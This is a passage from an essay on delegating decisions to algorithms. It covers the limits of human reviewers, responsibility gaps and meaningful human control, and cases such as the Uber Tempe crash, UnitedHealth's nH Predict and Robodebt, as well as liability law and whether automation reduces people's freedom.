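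In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the 2025 update had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The agency also has to establish what caused the later violations. If remote workers' answers caused many of them, another software update might not be enough.

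Outsiders can't work out how much the remote staff help. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says about 70 were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, about one for every 43. When Senator Markey's office asked seven driverless-vehicle companies how often their remote staff intervene, all refused to say. To estimate *c* and *s*, a regulator would need to know how often the cars ask for help, how often the answers are wrong, and what the cars would have done without help.

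### Rules that require a reviewer

Many laws and policies assume that a human reviewer is a safeguard. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 such policies from around the world, covering the use of algorithms by courts, police, welfare agencies and others. Nearly half restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, while the rest asked for human discretion or some meaningful human input. Green found that the policies seldom cited evidence that people could oversee algorithms effectively, and that most of the research suggested they couldn't.

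His more important claim is that these rules can do harm. An agency that wants to use a faulty or unfair algorithm can answer its critics by pointing to the official who has the final say. The rule makes the algorithm look acceptable without fixing it, and lets the agency and the vendor pass the blame to that official. Wilson and colleagues call the commercial version "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, and advise readers to ask for evidence that the person in the loop has any effect.

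Green would replace these rules with what he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify the choice in writing and provide evidence that any planned human review works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan. This is a demanding form of system-level control, and it raises the question of whether the algorithm should be used at all.

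Green's proposal has a drawback that he doesn't fully address. An agency that doesn't yet have the evidence he requires would have to keep its present arrangements, which may be worse. The bail judges never had to publish evidence that their overrides worked. A fairer rule would require the same evidence about the people who decide now, and let an agency gather the evidence in a limited trial.

John Zerilli and colleagues proposed a different test in *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem*. Except in special circumstances, they argued, nobody should use an algorithm for high-stakes or safety-critical decisions unless it is significantly "better than human" at that kind of decision. People tend to stop checking a tool that is usually right, so having a person review a weaker tool may not make it safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a doctor alone errs in 6% of cases and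 a program errs in 8%. If the doctor comes to rely on the program, correcting 20% of its errors and spoiling 1% of its correct answers, the error rate is 7.3%, which is worse than the doctor working alone. If the program errs in only 2% of cases and the doctor relies on it just as much, the error rate is 2.6%, which is slightly worse than the program alone but much better than the doctor alone.

The most dangerous system may therefore be one that is accurate enough for people to trust it but still makes too many mistakes to justify that trust. Whether a system deserves trust has to be judged separately for each kind of case. Doctors could still trust a program too much on children's scans even if it reads scans better than they do overall.

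### Making review work

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that reviewers could do much better if companies designed the work around them. Their paper is about AI agents that take many steps by themselves and whose users often approve requests one after another without reading them. Most of their proposals would also suit a narrow system.

Some proposals would have the reviewer record her own view before seeing the machine's answer, which stops her from anchoring on it and leaves a record for comparing her accuracy with the machine's. Software could handle checks that need no judgment, such as whether a dose is within the legal limit, so that she has to review only the rest. Other proposals would have employers enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks, have them regularly do the job without AI, and drop targets for the number of cases they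 approve. The reviewer also shouldn't benefit from approving a case.

The most useful proposal is probably to measure *c* directly by planting known errors among the real cases and counting how many the reviewer catches. A machine that errs 2% of the time makes only about 20 errors in 1,000 decisions, and nobody may know which they are. Planting 100 errors would give an estimate to within about 10 percentage points. It would also give reviewers something to find, which should help with the boredom Bainbridge described. An employer could estimate *s* by having a second expert judge the overrides without knowing which answer came from the machine. The main weakness is that planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, because a person had to think of them.

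Mitchell and colleagues admit that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may learn to satisfy whatever is measured instead of doing the job well. For example, if an employer counts the minutes spent on each case, reviewers can leave a case open without working on it. People also seem to dislike systems that make them think harder, so companies that sell such systems may lose customers to those that don't.

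Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns pages for a person to judge, they reply, whereas an agent takes actions, so someone has to follow its plan as it unfolds. That is a good reason to expect people to adapt more slowly, but they may still adapt. Several of the paper's proposals are new, and nobody has shown that the full set would make a reviewer good enough to improve a very accurate machine's decisions. It may be easier to avoid needing such a reviewer.

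### Giving people only the cases they do better

People could decide some cases themselves and leave the rest to the machine, instead of checking every decision by the machine. Suppose 80% of cases are routine and 20% are complicated, and everyone can tell which is which. The table gives invented error rates for two programs, with the same reviewer as before (*c* = 50%, *s* = 3%).

| Who decides | Routine cases | Complicated cases | All cases |
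|---|---|---|---|
| The person | 6% | 5% | 5.8% |
| Program A | 2% | 10% | 3.6% |
| Program A, with the person reviewing everything | 3.9% | 7.7% | 4.7% |
| Program A for routine cases, the person for complicated ones | 2% | 5% | 2.6% |
| Program B | 1% | 18% | 4.4% |
| Program B for routine cases, the person for complicated ones | 1% | 5% | 1.8% |

Dividing the cases between a person and a program produces better decisions than either makes alone, although having a person review every case made Program A's decisions worse. Program B is a poor choice to use alone, but it gives better results than Program A when the cases are divided, because the person takes the ones it handles badly. A company that chose its software by overall accuracy would buy Program A, even if it planned to divide the cases.

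*Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. In its model, a person and a machine each see only some of the facts about a case. The person sorts cases by what she can see and hands over each category in which she expects the machine to do better. The best machine for this arrangement can outperform the most accurate standalone machine by an arbitrarily large margin. Finding it is computationally hard in general, but efficient methods exist for some types of problem. In simulations, repeatedly retraining the machine on the categories people handed over often produced a good result, though not always the best one.

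In the model, the person knows how well she and the machine do in each category, but most people couldn't say how often they are wrong about complicated cases. The machine can instead select which cases to hand over, as Waymo's software did in Austin, but this helps only if the person is better at those cases. A worker looking through a car's cameras from another state may not be better than the software at seeing whether a bus's lights are flashing. Waymo could test this by sending its staff recorded scenes with known answers, and then have the cars refer only the kinds of questions that people answer more reliably than the software.

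Experiments give some support to dividing the work between people and AI. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, combinations of the two did better when each handled different parts of a task, although those experiments may also have differed from the others in other ways. The best evidence comes from a Swedish breast-screening trial by Kristina Lång and colleagues, with more than 105,000 women. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram there. In the trial, software scored each woman's scan for risk. For half the women, chosen at random, one radiologist read the scans with lower scores and two read those with the highest. The radiologists could also see what the software had flagged. In results published in 2025, radiologists found 29% more cancers in this group with 44% less reading. In the final results, published in 2026, slightly fewer women in this group had a cancer diagnosed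 between screenings, 1.55 per 1,000 compared with 1.76 in the other group.

So a hospital can use people's attention more carefully and get better results. But a radiologist still read every scan, so the trial doesn't show whether having one radiologist read the low-risk scans helped. The obvious next trial would leave the lowest-scoring scans to the software alone for half the women and have one radiologist read them for the other half. Researchers could then weigh any cancers that the software missed and the radiologist found against the number of healthy women called back for needless tests.

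## Who answers for a decision that no person made?

Suppose a hospital lets software clear the mammograms with the lowest risk scores without human review, and the software clears a woman who has cancer. She may want to know why, she may want money for the harsher treatment and lost wages, and she may want somebody to be at fault and to suffer for it. People call all of these accountability, but giving reasons, paying for harm and deserving blame don't always occur together. An insurer can pay her although nobody did anything wrong, and an engineer can explain the miss in detail without owing her anything. A manager who bought the software carelessly can deserve blame even if nobody ever finds out.

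Philosophers who write about AI and responsibility have worried mostly about blame, while most of the new law is about payment.

### The responsibility-gap argument

A responsibility gap is a harm for which it would be unfair to hold any person responsible, because nobody controlled or could foresee what the system did. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, introduced the idea by starting with ordinary products. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Users learn from a product's instructions, even unwritten ones, what it will do, which gives them control over it and therefore responsibility for what happens.

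Matthias thinks learning machines break this arrangement. His argument has four premises:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if he knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently.
2. A machine that keeps learning while it works changes its own rules, so its maker and its operator can't predict or control what it will do in a particular case.
3. Nobody else has that control either.
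4. Society won't give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work.

The first three premises imply that nobody is responsible for some of the harm these machines do, and the fourth implies that there will be more of it. One of his examples is a lift that learns a building's traffic patterns and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had adjusted its own program after leaving the factory.

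In "Killer Robots" (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons and reached the stronger conclusion that armies shouldn't use them. He added the premise that a war can be fought justly only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it. He argued that nobody would be responsible for deaths such a weapon caused, because its programmers may have warned that it could choose badly, the commander who sent it didn't choose its targets, and nobody can punish a machine, since it can't suffer. The added premise is plausible for war, in which people kill deliberately, but would be too strong for medicine, where patients sometimes die although everyone took proper care.

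Matthias's argument is weakest where it moves from "nobody could predict this error" to "nobody is responsible for it". The owner of a vicious dog can't predict whom it will bite, but he is responsible if he lets it loose in a playground. Matthias admits in a footnote that the lift's maker might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings. He calls this a different point, but I think it is central. He also says that a statistic, such as 97% of lifts running close to their best, doesn't help to assign responsibility because it is no guarantee against errors. But a hospital that knowingly uses software that misses one cancer in eight has accepted those misses, even if it can't predict which patients they will affect.

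His second premise also fits many present systems only loosely. The software in a driverless taxi usually stays the same until the company updates it. Engineers still can't predict how a large neural network will respond to every new scene, so the premise isn't entirely false. But they can test a fixed program much more thoroughly than one that changes every day, and they can deserve blame if they don't.

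In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard denies that there is any gap. He thinks responsibility is a flexible practice with several parts, which people can extend to new technology. They can demand an explanation from the designers, make the company change its product and take a dangerous machine out of service, all without finding a person who foresaw the harm. This works well for getting explanations and corrections, but less well for the woman whose cancer the software missed if she wants somebody to deserve blame, because withdrawing the software might protect the next patient without condemning anyone.

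The share of victims with nobody to blame can grow even as fewer people are harmed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human readers seriously harm 100 patients a year and that somebody was careless in 30 of those cases. Software that replaces them harms 20, and somebody was careless in 2. The share of victims who can't fairly blame anyone rises from 70% to 90%, but their number falls from 70 to 18. Anyone who objects to the software because that share rose has to explain why it matters more than seriously harming 80 fewer patients a year.

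John Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some responsibility gaps are welcome. People sometimes face choices in which every option wrongs somebody, such as who gets the last intensive-care bed, and letting a machine decide could spare them the guilt. That seems right about the doctor on the ward, but it doesn't cover whoever wrote the rule for allocating beds. That person had plenty of time to think about the rule and should have to defend it.

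### Two tests for meaningful human control

If gaps come from a loss of control, engineers and managers might prevent them by designing systems that stay under the right kind of control. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where diplomats liked it but had no settled definition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, proposed two necessary conditions for it, tracking and tracing.

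Tracking requires a system to respond to the human reasons that matter in a situation and the facts that bear on them, so that its behaviour would change to match if either were different. One image classifier failed this requirement even though it told wolves from huskies very accurately. It relied on snow in the background, because most of the wolf photographs had snow, and would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Its high score on familiar photographs therefore did not show that it was tracking the right thing.

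Tracing requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use who understands what the system can do and what effects it may have, and who also understands that others may rightly hold him or her responsible for those effects. The usual example is a drunk driver. He may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but he is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving.

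Suppose a weapon's programmers know its weaknesses but assume the commander is responsible for its use, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Each of them meets half of the tracing test but no one meets both halves, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count this as a real responsibility gap. The remedy is to train people and divide their duties clearly before anyone uses the system.

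Neither test requires a person to approve each decision. Someone can control a system from far away and long before it acts, so delegation is compatible with meaningful human control. Having a person present isn't enough for such control, since they may lack the information, time or ability to do anything useful.

Passing the tests does not guarantee good behaviour, because a system has to track the reasons of the relevant people, and those people can have bad reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it. There is no gap in that case, because the commander is plainly to blame. The tests also do not specify which reasons are relevant or how reliably a system has to respond to them. Two people who disagree about whether a bail algorithm should consider a defendant's children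 will disagree about whether it passes the tracking test.

### The safety driver in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over if something went wrong. She was looking down for much of the journey, and her phone was streaming a television talent show.

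Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and each time the classification changed, it lost track of where she was heading. Uber hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. The company had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, and a few months earlier it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. The investigators named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause, but listed Uber's poor safety culture, including weak supervision of its drivers, among the contributing factors.

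In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a position like Vasquez's a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure of the whole system, although that person had little control over it, and the technology and its maker are blamed less. Elish's main examples were the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

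Vasquez was still responsible, since watching the road was her job. But other people had assigned her to the kind of long, uneventful solo watch that Bainbridge warned about, and they could have predicted a lapse like hers, though not when it would happen. A few minutes of video could show a court what Vasquez did, whereas showing who at Uber was reckless would have meant reconstructing dozens of decisions by different people.

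All three kinds of accountability followed Herzberg's death, but each came from a different party. Uber paid members of her family in a settlement reached within two weeks. Federal investigators explained the crash in a detailed public report. Vasquez took the criminal blame. Having a person in the driver's seat made blame easy to assign, but it didn't ensure that the blame matched how much control that person had.

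### Who decided to stop Gene Lokken's care?

Gene Lokken was 91 when he fell and broke his leg and ankle in 2022. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, paid for a few weeks in a nursing facility and then decided he could go home. His family disagreed. According to Medscape's *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims*, he appealed and lost, and he stayed in the facility, at a cost of about $150,000, until he died about a year later.

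Lokken's estate and other patients are suing UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota. They allege that the company let an algorithm called nH Predict decide when to stop paying. The algorithm compares a patient with a database of six million others and estimates how long the patient will need care. UnitedHealth denies the allegation. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025) reports the company's position that only medical directors make coverage decisions and that the tool helps staff and families plan care.

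Both accounts could be partly true. A medical director may have signed every denial, and the algorithm's prediction may still have determined most of them. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the news site STAT found internal documents in which managers set clinical staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. Even if the goal applied to an average over many patients, it would leave little room for clinical judgment. The complaint also alleges that the company disciplined or dismissed staff who departed from the predictions, and told staff not to show the reports to patients or their doctors. If so, patients had no reasons they could challenge, even if a medical director signed every denial.

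The best-known number in the case is the 90% error rate that the plaintiffs attribute to the algorithm, but this is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. They also say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Out of 10,000 denials, that would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals, with nothing known about the other 9,980. People probably appeal when their case is strong, so the true error rate could be far below 90%, though 18 reversals out of 20 is still alarming.

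Better figures exist for the related decision of whether to pay for someone to enter a nursing facility at all. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (June 2026), by the US health department's inspector general, covers 19 companies that run private plans under Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. According to a summary by the medical association PALTmed, *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026), the companies refused 12% of requests, patients or their care providers appealed 18% of the refusals, and 95% of those appeals succeeded. Of every 1,200 refusals, nobody appealed 984, and the companies reversed about 205. For requests that UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth handled, the reversal rate was 97%, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth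 AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. These figures show that a right of appeal corrects few errors if most people don't use it, though they don't show what part nH Predict played.

The lawsuit survives on narrow grounds. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim ruled that federal law blocked most of the claims but not those for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith that goes with a contract. UnitedHealth's own plan documents had told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, so the court can ask whether the company kept its word. The case therefore depends on a promise in the small print, and a different insurer might have made no such promise. (Federal rules now separately require a health professional to review a denial on medical grounds.)

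In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on nH Predict's development and goals, including whether it was meant to replace doctors' decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) also requires the company to produce the savings it expected from buying naviHealth, the staff evaluations, and the records and membership of its internal AI Review Board. UnitedHealth doesn't have to disclose the source code, data or medical guidelines behind the tool, so the plaintiffs may learn what the company wanted from nH Predict without learning exactly why the tool gave Lokken the number it did.

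No court has yet decided who or what made the decisions. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) argues, among other things, that members overpaid for plans that didn't deliver the promised review. On 1 September the magistrate judge let UnitedHealth add a defence, the filed-rate doctrine, which can bar damages that would in effect change a price filed with a regulator. Three days later, in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), the company again denied the allegations.

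The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), from May, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to file their motion to represent a whole class of members and set a trial-ready date of around 6 December 2027. Those dates may change, because in its *Minute Entry* (2026) for the September hearing the court extended one deadline and told the parties to propose changes to others. Even on the May timetable, a trial would begin more than five years after Lokken's fall.

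### Robodebt needed only division

Officials can avoid answering for automated decisions even when the technology is simple. From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used a scheme known as Robodebt to recover welfare payments. A computer took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26 to get a fortnightly average, and compared that average with the income the person had reported each fortnight. If the average was higher, the government assumed that the person had under-reported and owed it money.

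Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when she claimed benefits. Averaging made it look as if she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those when she truthfully reported zero. The government then sent her a demand, and she had to disprove the debt with payslips that might be years old.

This was not a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense, because anyone could have predicted the error with simple arithmetic. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging in this way was unlawful without new legislation. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that such debts had no legal basis. The department didn't appeal. An appeal would have gone to a level of the tribunal that publishes its decisions. By accepting each loss, the department could keep sending demands without defending the method in public.

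The government conceded in court in November 2019 that one of these debts was unlawful. A class action established that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.73 billion from about 433,000 people. It repaid or cancelled the debts, paid A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 agreed to pay a further A$475 million. In 2023 a royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel witnesses, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and explained why it had gone wrong.

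Individual blame has been slower and lighter. In 2024 the public service commissioner found that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct 97 times between them, but the commissioner had no power to punish those who had left. Australia's anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate the six people the royal commission had referred to it. It agreed to investigate them in 2025, after a watchdog criticised how it had reached its initial refusal.

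Robodebt weakens the claim that advanced AI creates the accountability problem, since ministers and officials avoided giving reasons for years even though the method was easy to check. Automation still contributed to the harm. Staff had previously checked discrepancies by hand, including by asking employers, and the computer let the government skip that step for hundreds of thousands of people. A more complicated system would have made it even harder for the people who received demands for repayment to show what was wrong.

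### Making somebody pay

Matthias discussed moral and legal responsibility together, but the law has long made people pay for harm without proof that they deserve blame. If no one is liable for a harm, legislators can therefore fix that fairly easily by naming who must pay.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for how a government-authorised car drives itself. An authorised company answers to the regulator instead, and can be fined or lose its authorisation. Under a 2018 law, the insurer compensates injured people first and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The 2024 Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to find causes rather than assign blame. The company and its senior managers can be prosecuted for hiding or misstating safety information, but there is no equivalent crime of letting the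 car drive badly. The government expects the full system to be in place in late 2027.

The Act reduces the risk of another case like Vasquez's but doesn't remove it. Some cars will be able to prompt the person in the driver's seat to take over, and someone who fails to respond in time loses the immunity. How fair this is will depend on how much warning the car gives and on whether a person who has been reading for an hour can use that warning.

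The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right.

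The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or discrimination, so it would do little for someone if an algorithm wrongly refused them a loan or a job. A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped with some of those claims by making it easier to link a company's fault to an AI system's output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, because it saw no prospect of agreement. Many of the decisions that people debate delegating, including those about bail and welfare, mostly cause harms that the surviving directive doesn't cover.

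American courts can assign blame as well as costs. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Florida using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it, and the car ran through a junction, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It put the harm at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. Tesla has said it will appeal.

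Punitive damages exist to condemn and deter, so here a jury blamed the company that designed the system as well as the person using it. The plaintiffs almost didn't have the evidence they needed. Tesla said it couldn't find some important data from the crash, a failure it called an honest mistake. An outside hacker working with the plaintiffs recovered the data from the car's computer, but few injured people could afford such a case.

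California has dealt with a smaller problem. Police there couldn't ticket a driverless car for a moving violation, because a ticket needs a driver. When officers in San Bruno stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn in September 2025, they couldn't issue one. Since July 2026, police have been able to send the company a notice of noncompliance, which it must pass to the Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours. The notice itself carries no fine, but the department can consider it when deciding whether to restrict the company's permit, and a restriction could hurt the company much more than a fine would.

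| Legal measure | Reasons | Payment | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Yes, if inspectors investigate | Yes, the insurer pays first | Mainly for hiding or misstating safety information |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Partly, through court-ordered disclosure | Yes, but only for some kinds of harm | No, fault is irrelevant |
| Benavides verdict | Partly, through evidence at trial | Yes, if it survives an appeal | Yes, shared by driver and company |
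| California's notices | To the regulator, not the public | No | Weakly, as a mark against the company |

### Must delegation weaken accountability?

The accountability of AI systems should be compared with that of people, who are often poorly held to account for their decisions. A study of New York hospitals in 1984 found that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligent care filed a malpractice claim. American judges are immune from lawsuits over their rulings, so a wrongly jailed defendant can't sue the judge for damages. If a company's software made the decision and the law let him sue the company, he could seek compensation. But he would be worse off in another way if the software gave no reasons, since a judge usually has to give some explanation in open court, which an appeal court can review.

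Researchers could measure much of this by following 1,000 people harmed by human decisions and 1,000 harmed by decisions of the same kind delegated to AI, such as missed cancers. They would record how many in each group received a correct explanation, how many received compensation and how long it took, and in how many cases an independent panel thought somebody deserved blame. If delegation did worse only where companies could keep their records secret, the problem would be secrecy, which a legislature could fix. If it did worse even with full disclosure, the case for a real responsibility gap would be much stronger.

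The reasons for a decision are available if an investigator with full access to the system can say which facts produced the decision and what would have changed it. This is easy for a simple risk score but may not be possible yet for a large neural network. If the network outputs an explanation, the investigator could check it by changing the facts mentioned in the explanation and running the system again. If the decision stays the same, those facts weren't the reason for it.

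Blame depends more on what happens before launch. An agency could require a named executive to sign a statement of what the system is for, how often it is likely to be wrong, who will be harmed by its errors and what would make the company switch it off. This would apply the tracing test in writing. Unlike a medical director signing one of a hundred denials, the executive would have the time to investigate and the power to refuse. If the system then did harm within the stated limits, the public could judge whether the executive should have accepted them. If the statement was careless or false, the executive could be prosecuted. Victims of harm that nobody could reasonably have prevented would have an explanation and compensation but nobody to blame, as often happens when careful doctors fail to save a patient.

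## Can people lose freedom when decisions improve?

Explanations, compensation and blame matter mostly after a decision has gone wrong. But even when a system decides well, people might say it has made them less free. A passenger might say so after enjoying the lunch it picked, and a benefits claimant after getting exactly what the law allows. Whether they are right depends on what they mean by freedom, and three meanings matter here.

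Self-direction means running one's own life, even when one chooses badly. Non-domination means that nobody else has unchecked power to interfere in one's choices. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that people under such power are unfree even if it is never used. The standard example is a slave whose kindly master lets him do as he likes but could change his mind at any time. A law also interferes with people, but on Pettit's view it doesn't dominate them if they share control over it. Participation means taking part in public decisions that one can understand and challenge.

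People can have one of these freedoms without the others. The kindly master's slave makes most of his own daily decisions but is completely dominated. A taxpayer in a working democracy can't choose whether to pay, but can find out why he owes that amount and vote for someone who promises to change it.

### A lunch, a career and a benefits claim

A car might predict its passenger's tastes well enough to choose a lunch she will like more than the one she had in mind. If it drives her there without asking, she still loses a little self-direction. She would keep it if she had consented, because someone who asks for a surprise has chosen to be surprised. She would also keep it if she could easily change the destination. An explanation wouldn't help much, since learning that the car chose the noodle bar because she liked the last three doesn't make it her choice.

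Consent does less to protect her from domination. The company could start selling her lunch stops to restaurants next week, and it has that power over her even while it chooses well. She needs either a law that forbids such a change or the ability to notice it and switch to another company.

After five years of well-chosen lunches, the passenger may also gradually lose her sense of what she likes, and her consent to the next lunch would then mean less. That is only a guess about lunch, but the possibility is more worrying for larger choices. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) is concerned with how AI decision support can affect people's skills and the way they form their own values.

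Suppose a government system assigns everyone a career at eighteen and raises average satisfaction from 6 out of 10 to 7.2. Out of every 100 people, 80 go up to 8 and 20 drop to 4. The 20 have an obvious complaint, but it is harder to say what the 80 have lost, since they are more satisfied than they would have been.

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill gave two reasons for leaving such choices to people. One was that people usually know their own interests best, which no longer applies if the system predicts better. The other was that liberty is itself part of well-being. A defender of the system could answer that the 80 already counted any unhappiness about not choosing when they rated their lives 8 out of 10. Anyone who still objects has to hold that self-direction matters beyond how satisfied people feel. That is reasonable, but no satisfaction survey could prove it. The survey also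 has a weakness, because people who have never had a choice of career may learn to want the one they got.

The assigned workers are also dominated if officials can reassign them at will. The simplest remedy is to turn the assignment into advice. People who trusted the system would follow it and keep most of the benefit, and the rest could ignore it. A right to leave an assigned career would help only if employers hired people who had left theirs. Explanations would help the 20 show that the system had misjudged them, but would not give anyone a choice. Letting eighteen-year-olds sign up for life would not be enough either. Mill thought that people shouldn't be free to sell themselves into slavery, because they would be giving up the freedom that justified letting them decide.

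The third case is a benefits system that applies the law correctly to every claim and never gives reasons. It refuses a woman who isn't entitled to the money. She loses participation but not much self-direction, because the law would have denied her the money whoever applied it.

Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) gives the best-known argument that this loss matters. He adapts the term "algocracy" from earlier work in sociology and uses it neutrally to mean a system of government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit how people can take part. He argues that public decisions are legitimate only if people can participate in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder. He thinks good results don't cancel this problem, because legitimacy also depends on how a procedure treats people.

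Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each item to any free space, so a book can sit beside a kettle. Everyone understands the purpose, and the arrangement wastes less room. But the workers can't find anything without the software. Danaher fears that citizens will end up in the same position with their governments.

Danaher doesn't think it is enough for an official to tell the refused woman that the system is extremely good at identifying who is entitled. He thinks respecting citizens as equals means letting them examine the factors the system uses to decide, though they don't need every technical detail.

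*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* objects that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of people's rights or of what officials owe them. This is a serious problem for Danaher in the benefits case. If claimants are owed reasons only because reasons expose mistakes, a system that makes no mistakes can withhold reasons without wronging anyone.

But reasons have other uses. Suppose the system refused the woman because the law counts her disabled son's savings as hers. The system applied the rule correctly, but the rule may be a bad one, and she can't campaign against it if she doesn't know that it decided her case. Nobody outside the agency could know that the system was faultless, either, without seeing the reasons for at least some of its decisions.

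Consent and exit don't help her, because she needs the money and has no other government to apply to. An explanation would restore most of what she lost if it named the rule and the facts that decided her claim, and if she could dispute both. Danaher is pessimistic about this remedy because he expects many systems to be too complicated for ordinary people to follow, which would leave citizens dependent on experts to interpret them. That seems likely for software that has learned to flag fraud from millions of records, but it is much less likely for entitlement to benefits, because legislators have already written those rules in words.

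### What people will pay to decide for themselves

Economists have tried to measure how much people value making a decision themselves, apart from the results. This is difficult because people who keep a decision usually expect to choose better than someone else would. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, found a way to separate the two motives.

In the experiment, one member of each pair had the right to choose a project and decide how much effort to put into it. More effort cost more but made success more likely. She could hand this right to her partner, and she stated the minimum effort he would have to make for her to do so. At exactly that minimum, keeping the right and giving it up should have been equally attractive to her. Each option also amounted to a lottery with known odds and payoffs.

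Later the researchers offered her the same two lotteries with no decision attached, and measured how much guaranteed money each was worth to her. Someone who cared only about money would have valued them equally. On average, participants valued the lottery they would have had after handing over the right to decide about 17% more than the one they would have had by keeping it. So if keeping control gave someone a lottery worth 100 points, she typically gave up control only for one worth about 117, and the extra 17 points reflect how much she valued the right itself.

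That right also affected the partner's earnings, so some of the 17% may reflect a liking for power over somebody else. Freundt, Herz and Kopp removed this complication in *Choosing (not) to choose* (2026). They adjusted the prize in one of two lotteries until each participant was about equally happy with either, then asked whether the participant would pay to choose between the lotteries rather than let a stranger choose. The stranger received a fixed fee, so neither person's choice affected the stranger's pay.

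Of 1,422 participants, 53.8% would pay to choose for themselves, 19.1% wouldn't pay either way, and 27.1% would pay to have the stranger choose. On average, participants valued choosing at 5.0% of the lottery's value. That is much less than 17%, perhaps because the experiment left out power over others, though its simpler and more precise method may also explain the difference.

When a coin toss would replace the stranger, the average price fell from 67 points to 33. So a good part of what people were paying for seems to have been freedom from another person's will, which is closer to non-domination than to self-direction. (Some participants may also have disliked leaving things to chance, and the experiment couldn't separate the two motives.)

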